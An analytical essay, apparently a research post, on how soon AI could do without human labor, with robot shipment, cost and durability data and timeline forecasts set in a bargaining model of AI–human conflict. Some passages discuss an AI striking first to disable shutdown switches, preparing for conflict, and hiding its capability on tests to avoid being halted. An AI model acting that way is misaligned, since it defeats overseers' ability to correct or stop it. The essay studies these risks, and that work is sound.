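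Some readers of the post doubted that an early AI would reason so carefully. A system that can write excellent software may still be bad at thinking about its own future, in which case some AIs would attack too soon and others would wait too long. Another commenter thought takeover was the wrong default, since an AI weaker than the rest of the world combined has less risky ways to get what it wants, such as openly admitting that its values are different.

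The early AI in Redwood Research's proposal for deals is an extreme case because it has little to gain from either waiting or acting now. An AI that expects to stay in use for years while robots spread through the economy would be much harder to satisfy.

Ten years of peace with such an AI would be weak evidence that it accepted the settlement. While c_A is high, an AI that is content with its share and an AI that is waiting for more robots have the same reason to behave well. Their behavior would differ only once c_A was low.

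### The temptation to move first

Goldstein notes that the rising side may foresee a preventive attack and strike first, so an AI that expects one from humans might not be able to wait. A planned halt could prompt such a strike, particularly if the AI learned of the plan long before humans could carry it out.

A fall in c_A makes this kind of war more likely even if the odds of a war that both sides enter at once stay the same. Fearon shows that no peace is self-enforcing if striking first improves a side's chance of winning by more than c_A + c_H. In the one-period example, this sum falls from 0.65 to 0.20, so only an enormous first-strike advantage would break the peace at the start, but a moderate one is enough later. The advantage could easily be large here, since people who moved first might switch off most of an AI's computers, and an AI that moved first might disable the switches.

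Repeated trade would not solve the problem, because the side caught off guard may not survive to trade again. Fearon doubts that surprise often causes wars by itself. He thinks it more often makes other causes worse by leaving fewer terms that both sides would keep. Even in July 1914, when European leaders thought the advantage of attacking first was very large, they did not reason that one side was bound to attack no matter what they agreed.

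### Why a capable AI might look weak

An AI threatened with a halt can respond less violently by appearing too weak to be worth halting. In Mohseni's model, this benefits a highly capable AI if such AIs are fairly rare and it loses little by hiding compared with what it gains by continuing. Humans still let low-scoring AIs continue because most of them are weak.

An aligned AI might also score low on capability tests on purpose because it believed, correctly, that people would be better off with its help, so catching an AI doing this would not show that its goals were bad. Humans would learn little about capability from the tests in exactly the cases where they needed that information to decide. If highly capable AIs became common, humans could no longer trust a low score at all.

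Independence from human labor is harder to hide than capability, so an AI would have less reason to underperform on tests if the decision to halt depended on how much work people still did. This rule would have a large gap, though, because an AI that couldn't hide existing robots could still hide how quickly it could design and build more.

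## How close are robots to doing the remaining physical work?

Robots already do a few repetitive jobs commercially in factories and warehouses. They cannot yet do most of the varied work that AI depends on, such as replacing a failed pump or servicing a chip-making machine. Specialized machines can take over some of this work, but the scattered odd jobs that Lee describes require general-purpose robots, which can switch between tasks. Most of those now on sale are humanoids, two-armed machines on legs or wheels that fit into workplaces built for people.

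### Where the robots go

Makers shipped more than 38,000 humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint published by the Russian news agency Prime (2026). In all of 2025 they shipped a little over 13,000, according to figures in Fortune (2026), and the American makers Tesla and Figure each shipped a few hundred at most.

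Counts of humanoid robots for the first half of 2026 vary a lot. Counterpoint Research (2026) gives more than 22,000 worldwide, while TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) cites a Chinese industry report that puts China's shipments alone above 40,000. The three counts probably use different definitions of a humanoid.

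Few of these robots do the work that AI needs. In Counterpoint's breakdown, more than 60% went to entertainment, research and collecting training data, and another 19% to guiding visitors and serving customers. Manufacturing took 13% and warehouses 5%, a total of about 4,000 robots in six months. TechNode reports that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70%, but "commercial" may well include entertainment, such as robots rented to dance at shopping centers.

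The share of humanoids going to factories may be growing. UBTECH, which sells mainly to car and electronics makers, shipped about 1,000 humanoids in the first half of the year and, based on Counterpoint's market shares, about 3,200 in the third quarter. But Eastmoney (2026) attributes most of that quarter's growth to parks, shops and other public places.

Cotra guesses that AI needs tens of millions of workers. If this year's 38,000 humanoids all ran around the clock and did as much work per hour as a person, they would supply the working hours of about 185,000 people. That is less than 1% of the labor needed if AI depends on 20 million workers.

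### What an hour of robot work costs

A small humanoid costs less than most new cars. Unitree, a Chinese maker, sells its child-sized G1 for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly wants to sell its full-size Optimus for $20,000 (Binder, 2026, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*). Robots for industrial work can cost far more. The American company Agility Robotics expects to charge about $200,000 for the next version of its warehouse robot, Digit, plus $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Customers can also rent one for $8,500 a month (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*).

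A robot's cost per hour depends mostly on how many hours it works. *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (Chaddha and Minevich, 2026) uses Agility's own estimate that a robot costs $400,000 over five years. That comes to $40 an hour if the robot works one shift and $20 if it works two. Agility puts the full cost of a human worker at $30 an hour, so the robot is cheaper only if it works more than about 2,700 hours a year.

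That comparison assumes a robot gets as much done in an hour as a person. JPMorgan estimates that it currently takes about two humanoids to match one worker. If this were true of Digit, each robot would have to work more than 5,300 hours a year, or nearly 15 hours every day, before it saved any money. The $2 an hour in the article's title covers electricity, software and scheduled maintenance, but not the cost of the robot itself.

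Robot prices affect how many robots companies buy in peacetime. They matter less to what an AI could do after a conflict, because if it had nobody left to hire, even a robot that cost $80 an hour would be worth running.

### Trials and paid work

The best trial results come from single, repetitive tasks. Xinhua (2026) reported figures supplied by robot companies it visited in the Chinese province of Zhejiang. One company said its G2 robot had completed 2,283 tasks without a mistake in eight hours at an electronics company. But a robot that averaged one mistake in every 760 tasks, or one every two or three hours at the G2's pace, would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect run that long.

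Another company's robot picks up cut pieces of cloth and feeds them to sewing machines. It separates the pieces correctly 97% of the time, but only with one type of garment and one fabric. At 1,000 pieces a day, it would leave about 30 for a person to sort out. The company's manager says such robots can do single steps well but cannot yet run a whole process without people.

Makers rarely publish success rates for unfamiliar tasks. AgiBot, the largest maker, ran a more revealing trial in November 2026, when six of its robots worked a 24-hour shift in a Shanghai convenience store. *Automation exception logs (robotics)* (Neely, 2026) reports that they completed 1,730 tasks and that four finished the shift. Of the two that did not, one left the shop after a full bin blocked its way, and the other could not stock the shelves. The robots averaged 12 to 18 tasks each per hour, depending on how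 long the two that failed kept working.

In the same week, Xiaomi had two humanoids sort parts in a factory for eight hours. The company reported no malfunctions but would not say how many parts the robots sorted, so the trial is evidence of their endurance but not their productivity. BMW is also expanding humanoid tests at its plants in Spartanburg and Leipzig (eWeek, 2026).

Digit has the best-documented record of work for customers. It has logged more than 65,000 hours at nine sites, about as many as 33 full-time employees work in a year. The Robot Report describes the work as mostly loading machines and sorting goods. Digit moved more than 100,000 plastic crates for the logistics company GXO in 2025, or about 270 a day, which one person could probably move in a shift.

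Agility earns little from this. According to Sankar (2026), in *Agility Robotics*, the company had sales of $1.8 million in 2025 and an operating loss of $140 million. About $1.1 million of those sales were to related parties, mainly one of its own investors. The company has an order for 1,000 robots worth more than $300 million, but the money depends on milestones it has yet to meet.

### Breakdowns and repairs

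A robot that works well for a day may not last a year. Hands are a particular weakness. A manager at one Chinese robot company told Yicai (2026) that some hands it had bought broke after lifting five-kilogram loads about 50 times. Inspire Robots, which made them, called this an isolated case and said its hands had lasted up to a million cycles in tests under load.

Dong Qinpeng, who develops robots at the warehouse automation company Geek+, gives a less extreme estimate. He says a warehouse robot has to grasp 8,000 to 10,000 objects a day, while the leading hands last for 300,000 to 500,000 grasps, so they would wear out in one to two months. Two-finger grippers last much longer but cannot handle the variety of goods in a warehouse, so Geek+ settled on three fingers.

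The hands that broke after 50 lifts cost less than 10,000 yuan a pair, or about $1,500. If hands at that price lasted a month, replacing them would cost up to $18,000 a year per robot. By comparison, Agility expects to spend about $15,000 a year on all of Digit's software and maintenance.

The rest of the body can fail too. People's Daily Online (2026) reported in November that an operator withdrew a Unitree G1 from a robot race up Mount Tai because it had overheated. Agility assumes that each Digit will last five years, but in 2025 it wrote down equipment, mostly robots at customers' sites, by $2.8 million. Sankar suspects that the company retired some older models early.

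Makers publish little about how long their robots run between failures. The city of Beijing's target for 2028 is more than 2,000 hours between failures and a working life of more than five years (Cheng, 2026, The Beijing News). A robot that met the target and ran around the clock would break down about every 12 weeks.

A million such robots would break down about 4.4 million times a year. If each repair took four hours (an invented figure), the repairs would occupy about 10,000 technicians, or one for every hundred robots. The fleet could do the work of hundreds of thousands of people or more, but most of it would stop within months if the technicians left. If the robots could do the repairs themselves, the work would take only 0.2% of their time. A fleet that breaks down often could therefore still be self-sufficient, as long as machines can fix it.

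### Is the main problem control or hardware?

Cotra thinks humanoRobots are of little use mainly because of their control software, which perceives the surroundings and decides how to move. Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, agrees. He points out that people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines for decades, including handling radioactive material since the late 1940s, building undersea structures and performing surgery. Amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers worked by a cable. If a competent operator can do this much with crude hardware, a competent AI should be able to as well.

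His examples prove a little less than he suggests. Surgical robots and submersibles do not have to be cheap, and specialists look after them. An amputee with a hook can feel the pull of the cable and often has another hand. But the examples still make it hard to argue that a machine needs anything like a human hand to be useful.

The case that hardware is what holds robots back starts with touch. A robot has to apply the right force to pick something up without crushing it, and the human hand is full of sensors for this. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Collier summarizes an essay by Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum. Brooks argues that no sensors can yet record what a hand feels in enough detail to train a robot. Collier adds the usual reply that robots could make do with different sensors, just as self-driving cars use lidar and radar to make up for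 cameras that are worse than human eyes.

Lee worries at least as much about durability. A human body heals from cuts and can work for decades, whereas a robot prototype might run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. He cites Starship's delivery robots, which are boxes on wheels that travel at four miles an hour. When he saw them six years earlier, they needed no hardware breakthrough and seemed ready to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still not everywhere, and Lee suspects maintenance and thin profits are part of the reason.

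He accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs, perhaps after someone fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs. That makes durability the more important part of his objection. Binder offers a partial answer, calculating that robots and computer chips would be such a small part of a fully automated economy that a tenfold rise in their cost would barely slow its growth. Robots that wore out ten times as fast would have roughly the same effect. But his economy has no human workers, so the calculation assumes that machines can already make and install the replacements.

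The research group Epoch AI found that the largest models for controlling robot arms and hands are trained with only about 1% as much computing power as leading models in other fields, and that a shortage of data seems to be holding them back, according to multipliercg's *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*. Text for training chatbots was already on the internet, but people have to produce most robot data by running robots. Xinhua describes a new training center near Ningbo where 40 robots should eventually produce at least 90 hours of useful training data a day, or about 33,000 hours a year. If data is the limit, putting more robots to work will help, as Cotra expects, but it will help less if their hands cannot record the sensations that Brooks thinks matter most.

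The recent failures have different causes. A person steering the robot in the Shanghai store would probably have found a way around the bin, which suggests a problem of control. A hand that wears out in a month is a hardware problem, and better software would do little to fix it. AgiBot had both kinds of problem when it put robots into a tablet factory in December 2025. It had expected an easy start, but Yicai reports that it had to fix dozens of faults in software, parts and communications.

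To separate the two explanations, a skilled technician could attempt a real repair by operating a robot remotely, and an AI could then attempt the same repair with the same robot. If the technician succeeded and the AI failed, the problem would be control. If both failed, the robot's body would be the likelier cause, though the technician might also fail because the remote controls did not transmit touch. To test durability, companies would have to leave the robots at work for a year and publish a record of every repair the robots needed.

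To judge how close robots are, Cotra wants to see a graph of how fast robot hands are improving, and to know whether anyone could build a great hand for $100 million. If they could, the obstacle would be cost rather than knowledge. Lee is watching the number of humanoid robots, their price and how easy they are to repair. He says a rapid rise in their number would be a sign that he was wrong. By that standard, this year's shipments are some evidence against his view, although most of the robots are not doing the jobs he has in mind.

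Whether control or hardware is holding robots back matters for a settlement because it affects how much warning people would get before the AI's independence, θ, rises. If the problem is control, a software update could make every existing robot more useful at once, and θ could jump. If the problem is hands and motors, factories will have to build better ones first, and people can see that happening.

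### Robots that build robots

A fleet of robots could do all the visible work and still depend on people for its parts. Closure is the share of its parts and inputs that an automated industrial system can make itself. The idea grew out of work by the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the late 1940s described a machine that could follow a stored description to build a copy of itself, and then copy the description too. Arthur Burks completed the work and published it in 1966.

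In one version, von Neumann's self-replicating machine only had to assemble ready-made parts. He recognized that this might leave out the more important half of the problem. For robots, it leaves out most of the problem, because making motors, sensors and chips is much harder than assembling them into a robot.

A 1980 NASA study examined a factory that could reproduce itself on the Moon. A "seed" of about 100 tons would mine lunar soil and use it to build more of the factory. The designers thought it might make sense to keep sending a small share of the parts from Earth. These "vitamin parts", such as microchips and ball bearings, weigh little but are hard to make. A factory like this could make more than 90% of its own weight and still need deliveries to grow.

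Today's robot makers are far from closure. AgiBot only began choosing suppliers for some of the main components of its G2 robot in early 2025, and it struggled to find any that met its standards. One quality engineer it hired spent more than three months at a supplier before first visiting AgiBot's office.

Even if robots could do almost all the physical work, AI would still depend on people if the remaining work were essential. For example, if robots could run 99.9% of ASML's 5,000 or more suppliers, about five would still need people, and a strike at any of those five could eventually stop ASML from producing its chip-making machines.

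*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 technologies an AI would need to survive without people, including self-repair, a supply of spare parts and self-replication. Yamakawa concludes that developing all of them could take more than a century with current technology. But he got the difficulty ratings by asking chatbots, so the list is more useful than the time estimate.

### Why the last task matters more for leverage than for growth

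Binder argues that a few jobs machines can't do would not hold back growth for long. Suppose production consists of 20 tasks that take equal amounts of labor, and machines come to do 19 of them. The people who did those 19 can move to the last one, so output can grow 20-fold before labor runs short. Binder thinks someone will probably have automated the last task by then.

The same last task can give people a lot of leverage. If every product needs it and machines can't do it at all, output falls to zero if people stop doing it, however much of the other work machines do. The table assumes that AI now needs 20 million workers and that every task takes the same amount of labor.

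| Share of tasks people still do | Growth possible before labor runs short | Workers needed at today's output | Output if they all stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 10 million | None |
| 5% | 20-fold | 1 million | None |
| 1% | 100-fold | 200,000 | None |
| 0.1% | 1,000-fold | 20,000 | None |
| 0% | No limit from labor | None | All of it |

The first two columns of numbers change gradually, while the last changes only at the end. An economist who measured automation by its effect on output would see steady progress and could easily miss the step that ended human leverage.

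At first, though, competition between workers would weaken this leverage. When machines had just taken over 19 out of 20 tasks, up to 20 people would be available for each remaining job, unless it required a rare skill. Growth would slowly reverse this, and once output had grown 20-fold, everyone would have work again and the AI would have no spare workers to turn to.

### Slower substitutes, stockpiles and redesign

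Robots may be able to do the last task, but inefficiently. Suppose a unit of output takes one robot-hour for each of the 19 automated tasks, and a robot would need k hours for the task people do. If people stop working, each unit takes 19 + k robot-hours instead of 19, so the AI can produce a fraction θ = 19/(19 + k) of its full output. Under Mohseni's exchange condition, the AI would concede at most 1 − θ in return for human labor.

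| Robot-hours for the last task, k | Independence, θ | Limit on what the AI would concede, 1 − θ |
|---|---|---|
| Robots cannot do it | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Even if robots took ten times as long on the remaining physical tasks as on other tasks, they would remove about two-thirds of human workers' leverage. This calculation assumes that robots can switch freely between tasks and that their mistakes do not ruin the product, which is doubtful in a chip factory.

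People could also fail to notice the change. Companies would keep employing people for the last task as long as they were faster and cheaper than robots, so the factory's staff would look the same as before. But people's leverage would depend on how well robots could do the task without them, and nobody would know that without testing it.

Stockpiles give an AI more time to replace human labor. Suppose an AI has three years' supply of whatever people make for it, and its robots need five years to learn to make those goods themselves. Production then stops for two years. If the AI values each year's output at 99% of the previous year's, it loses only about 2% of the value of all its future output. At 90%, it loses about 14%. A patient AI could accept such a loss, provided its chips and power supply survived the gap.

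How well stockpiling works depends on the item. Ball bearings keep for years, but nobody can store an emergency repair. Some stockpiles would also have to be enormous. If robot hands lasted a month, a three-year supply for a million robots would be 36 million pairs. Inspire Robots shipped a little over 10,000 hands in 2025.

Redesign can remove the task altogether. Binder notes that production requires dexterity partly because engineers designed it for workers with hands. A robot does not need to grip a drill if the drill is part of its arm. Microsoft's sealed data center similarly operated without repairs.

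Companies make such redesigns to save money, without considering a conflict, so human leverage could shrink even if robot hands never got much better. Redesign is less useful in an emergency, because an AI that had already lost its workers would have to build the new equipment in the old factories, which might be stalled without the work those people did.

These ways around the last human task can be combined. A stockpile can keep production going while slow robots learn the task or engineers replace the process with one that doesn't need it. The task therefore gives humans lasting leverage only if its output is hard to stockpile, the process is hard to replace, and a machine can hardly do the task even badly. Repairs to chip-making machines may meet all three conditions today, but most factory work probably does not.

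### Biological and microscopic machines

An AI might also find a way to do this work without robots. Cotra can imagine a superintelligent system directing people and robots in laboratory research until they produce tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Living cells show that something very small can make all its own parts from simple ingredients. But bacteria don't build computers or generate power for data centers, and no one knows how to make bacteria that do.

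Cotra thinks it is hard to justify giving this route a very low probability. Lee thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a way to do it, but that the technology could take decades to develop. They disagree mainly about how fast a mind far better than the best human scientists could invent something radically new, and figures on robots cannot settle that. If the route worked, people who judged an AI's independence by counting robots and factories would get little warning.

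## How fast could the dependence on human labor end?

AI will stop depending on human labor when it can do the thinking that people now do, there are enough machines for the physical work, and no essential task remains that only people can do. Forecasts of when this will happen range from the early 2030s to the 2070s. Most of the disagreement is about the physical work. People who expect AI to outperform human experts soon can still differ by decades on when it could operate without miners and technicians.

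These changes overlap, so dependence on human labor would end when the slowest one finishes, which is earlier than adding up the time each one takes would suggest. Companies are already building robots while AI's abilities are still growing. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Cotra says her forecast assumes that the automation of software and of physical work will advance in parallel.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

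*Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) describes three thresholds that machines could cross in any sector of the economy. The first is adequacy, when machines alone can produce anything at all. The second is parity, when losing the AIs would slow the sector down more than losing all the people. The third is supremacy, when output would rise if the people left. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a person who teams up with a chess program can only defer to its moves, while still using resources such as food.

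An AI's independence, θ, reaches 1 at supremacy, but its value at parity depends on how much people could produce without the AIs. If people alone could produce 10% of current output, parity arrives when θ passes 0.1, and an AI in Mohseni's model would still concede up to 90% of resources for human help. If people alone could produce 80%, parity arrives only when θ passes 0.8, and the AI would concede at most 20%. We therefore can't tell from the date of parity alone how much leverage humans would have left.

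Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research, which happens mostly on computers, and to AI production, which covers everything needed to make and run AI, including chips, chip factories and power plants. The labor part of c_A depends mainly on production. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives her median dates for parity as early 2030 in research and mid-2032 in production. In April 2026 she expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, and to reach supremacy within a year of parity.

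The gap of about two and a half years between her two parity dates is short for a change that involves mines and power stations. She reasons that AIs produced by automated research could learn new skills, such as operating robots or making chips, from far less data than today's systems need. The main remaining task would then be to manufacture enough machines and put them to work.

The Redwood Research post gives somewhat later dates, with medians of early 2031 for parity in AI research and late 2034 for a version of production parity that also includes winning wars. That version suits the analysis of settlements because it covers both the AI's cost of conflict, c_A, and its chance of winning, w. According to the post, the gap between two medians shouldn't be read as the expected wait, because delays are sometimes very long and these cases push the later median back. For one pair of milestones,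 the medians are about 3.5 years apart, but the expected wait once the earlier one arrives is only about 1.75 years. If AI research reached parity, people might have less time to prepare for production parity than the published dates suggest.

### When could AI do the thinking?

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* that its agents had completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If the odds of success kept growing at the same rate, the overall figure would reach 90% around February 2028. But researchers also have to decide which tasks are worth doing, and success on assigned tasks does not measure that.

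*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR found that Anthropic's AI capabilities improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. Much of the evidence is redacted.

Cotra argues that doubling the overall pace of AI progress requires researchers to speed up by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Improving algorithms takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and AI speeds up only the labor, the labor has to speed up by the square of this factor, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, so she estimates that labor must speed up roughly tenfold.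 Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has changed its dates several times this year:

- In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They later raised this to about 75%.
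- In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.
- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, said that their dates had become only slightly earlier.
- In November, after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

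The November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. It changed a lot in under three months, and the group's model had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration the group now infers from METR's report. The evidence was therefore very surprising, and the model left out a lot. Several simpler methods in the same post, such as extending recent trends, give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

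Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the direction is right but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) changes mainly one assumption in the AI Futures model. An AI's judgment of whether its work has real value is hard to measure, so it might improve only a sixth as fast as the rest of the AI's research skill. This change moves the model's date for AI that beats top experts from June 2027 to February 2029. This kind of judgment might also matter in a chip factory, where a bad decision can take months to show up.

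Others expect a longer wait. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses deliberately conservative assumptions and gives a median date of late 2032 for automating more than 99% of AI research and development. It came out in February, before the acceleration at Anthropic was known. According to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

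Forecasting platforms and expert surveys are even further apart. An aggregate of forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold gave even odds of human-level AI by 2030. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for machines that could take over every occupation. The two questions describe nearly the same thing, so the 69-year difference suggests that the respondents hadn't thought either date through. The survey is also too old to be strong evidence now.

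### Two estimates of how fast robots could multiply

An AI that could do all cognitive work would still need humans or robots to do physical work. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimates how quickly robots could double in number if they built each other. The estimate assumes today's physical technology and plentiful AI to control the robots.

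One of Forethought's methods compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all that output went into more factories and machines, the stock would double in about two years. Forethought expects AI management to cut this time by a factor of two to four. It also expects robots to offset their own cost by working day and night, so its estimate of the doubling time is a year or less.

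Its other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours, and twice as productively, would do work worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories that quickly would be very expensive, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. AI could then halve that time by replacing the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price.

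The payback method depends heavily on how productive the robot is. Agility's Digit, at $400,000 over five years, would take about a year and a half to earn back its cost if it worked around the clock and did as much per hour as a $30-an-hour worker. If it took two Digits to match one worker, as JPMorgan estimates for humanoids in general, the payback time would be about three years. Forethought gives this method less weight than the other and calls the whole note rough. Its final estimate, that early doublings would probably take on the order of a few years, is looser than its calculations.

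Binder uses more detailed data from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other, along with the buildings and equipment each one holds. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

A simple case shows how to calculate a growth rate from such data. Suppose factories worth $100 produce $120 of goods a year and use up $40 in materials and $10 in repairs. If the remaining $70 goes straight into building more factories, the stock doubles in about a year. In a real economy, industries supply each other, so we have to find a mix of industries in which all grow at the same rate and none runs short of inputs. Von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest such rate.

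Binder adds the robots and chips that would replace human workers, and finds that a fully automated American economy could double its output roughly every year. Allowing for construction time, each doubling would take well under two years. Today's economy grows far more slowly because there would be nobody to staff extra factories, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Even if an automated economy consumed half its output, it would still double every 20 months.

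The beginning would be slower, because the world has few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. Binder models this transition separately, using 71 industries. In that model, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and then again in two, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years.

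### How far to trust the estimates

The two estimates agree partly because they share a method. Forethought credits Binder with suggesting the comparison of factory output with capital, so his later estimate refines that approach and is not fully independent evidence for it. His tables improve on the earlier comparison by accounting for the large share of manufacturing output, such as food and clothes, that can't be used to build a factory, and for the mines and power stations that a robot economy would also need.

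Averages over 402 industries can still hide a bottleneck. ASML's machines make up a tiny part of industrial spending, so a table of purchases gives them little weight, yet advanced chip production would stop without them. Such a table also leaves out what a factory's staff know.

Natural resources seem a weaker objection. Mining is about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its costs would slow growth only a little. Cheap oil would run short once the economy had grown severalfold. Binder estimates that an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

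Governments might forbid the robots, but Binder expects at least one country to allow them for the profits. This seems right over decades, but a delay of even five or ten years would matter a lot to a settlement signed now.

Few complex machines have doubled every year for long. According to Forethought, the world's robots took six years to double most recently. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years while demand was strong. War production has grown faster. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, report that growth in annual American fighter plane output rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War. But the government could order car factories to make weapons, and production fell sharply when the war ended.

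Both estimates also allow for faster growth later. Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the robot stock, as mass production makes robots cheaper. Neither method estimates when robots will be good enough to start the process, which is what Cotra and Lee disagree about most.

### From today's robots to 20 million

Suppose that AI needed 20 million robots to replace the people who sustain it. A stock of 100,000 useful robots would have to double 7.6 times to reach that number. That would take about 8 years if each doubling took one year, 15 if each took two, and 46 if each took six, as the latest doubling did.

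Today's starting point is lower. Makers have shipped about 51,000 humanoids since the start of 2025. If about 18% of them work in factories and warehouses, as in Counterpoint's figures for the first half of 2026, roughly 10,000 are doing the kind of work AI needs.

| Time per doubling | From 100,000 robots | From 51,000 (all recent humanoids) | From 10,000 (in factories and warehouses) |
|---|---|---|---|
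| 6 months | 4 years | 4 years | 5 years |
| 1 year | 8 years | 9 years | 11 years |
| 2 years | 15 years | 17 years | 22 years |
| 6 years | 46 years | 52 years | 66 years |

The six-month row is the recent trend in humanoid production, according to Denain and Rivière. They consider it a poor guide because it started from a tiny number and most buyers so far want robots for research or publicity. The six-year row covers robots of all kinds, including industrial arms, whose production doubles only about every eight years. Machines that AI can use for many different jobs would probably spread faster.

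The target of 20 million is uncertain, but the timeline depends much more on whether a doubling takes one year or six. Robots that worked around the clock and matched people hour for hour could replace 20 million workers with about 4 million machines, which would save a little over two doublings. If AI needed 80 million workers instead, it would take two more doublings.

If AI makes robots cheaper to build, the later doublings take less time. Suppose the first three take a year each, the next three take six months each, and the ones after that take three months each. Going from 100,000 to 20 million then takes 4.9 years instead of 7.6.

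Denain and Rivière of Epoch AI also estimate what the supply chain could deliver. They imagine that robots become able to do most manual work and that demand for them surges at the end of 2027. They assume that human engineers and workers expand production without the robots' help. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world's entire supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

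On these assumptions, production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 looks clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million looks plausible. If production then doubled every year, the total number built would reach 20 million between about the end of 2031 and early 2034. Breakdowns would push these dates back. The surge also depends on robots improving a great deal within about a year, and today's humanoids give little reason to expect that.

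People would build most of these robots. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would first take about 40,000 construction workers, then 40,000 to 120,000 factory staff. Human labor might become more important to AI for a while. Forethought expects AI to direct manual workers before robots replace them. It thinks physical output could grow roughly tenfold, helped by better-run companies and former office workers moving into manual jobs. Binder also expects more people to work in factories during the boom. The AI's loss from a general refusal to work could therefore peak a few years before that loss fell sharply.

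### How long would the last tasks take?

The hardest part to forecast is how long it will take to cover the last human tasks. Lee points to Waymo, whose self-driving software handled about 99% of situations correctly ten years ago. How long it would take to reach 99.99% proved very hard to predict. He thinks even after someone builds a robot with all the necessary abilities, it would take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million to a billion that were affordable and easy to repair.

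Lee expects companies to use specialized machines for 95–99% of a job, hire a person for the rest, and then scale up this combination of machines and people. AI production could grow enormously this way while θ stays at 0. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn the remaining tasks at about the same time, as language models did with coding, conversation and essay writing.

Growth could also delay the last step of automation. Binder thinks 20-fold growth is possible with one task in 20 left to people. That growth would take 4.3 years at one doubling a year, or 8.6 years at one doubling every two years. Until then, companies could save on wages by automating the remaining task, but no labor shortage would force them to. They might leave it until last if it was difficult and employed few people.

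An AI preparing for a conflict would instead want to automate the tasks that production could not continue without, even where the savings were small. If robots took over such tasks before it made commercial sense, that would be a reason for suspicion.

### The forecasts side by side

Mowshowitz points out that people discussing AI timelines often predict different things, such as an ability, a physical effect or the point at which humans lose control. The table separates forecasts about thinking from forecasts about tasks that also require physical work. The dates are medians unless the table gives a probability.

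| Forecast | Made in | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Thinking** | | | |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | A company would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| ronbodkin | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually everything | February 2029 |
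| Cotra | April 2026 | Parity in AI research | Early 2030 |
| METR | February 2026 | AI does over 99% of AI research and development | Late 2032 |
| **Thinking and physical work** | | | |
| Cotra | April 2026 | Parity in AI production | Mid-2032 |
| Redwood Research | Spring 2026 | Parity in AI production and war | Late 2034 |
| Cotra, in Cotra and Lee | 2026 | Self-sufficient AI | More likely than not within 10 years |
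| Erdil, in Patel | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |
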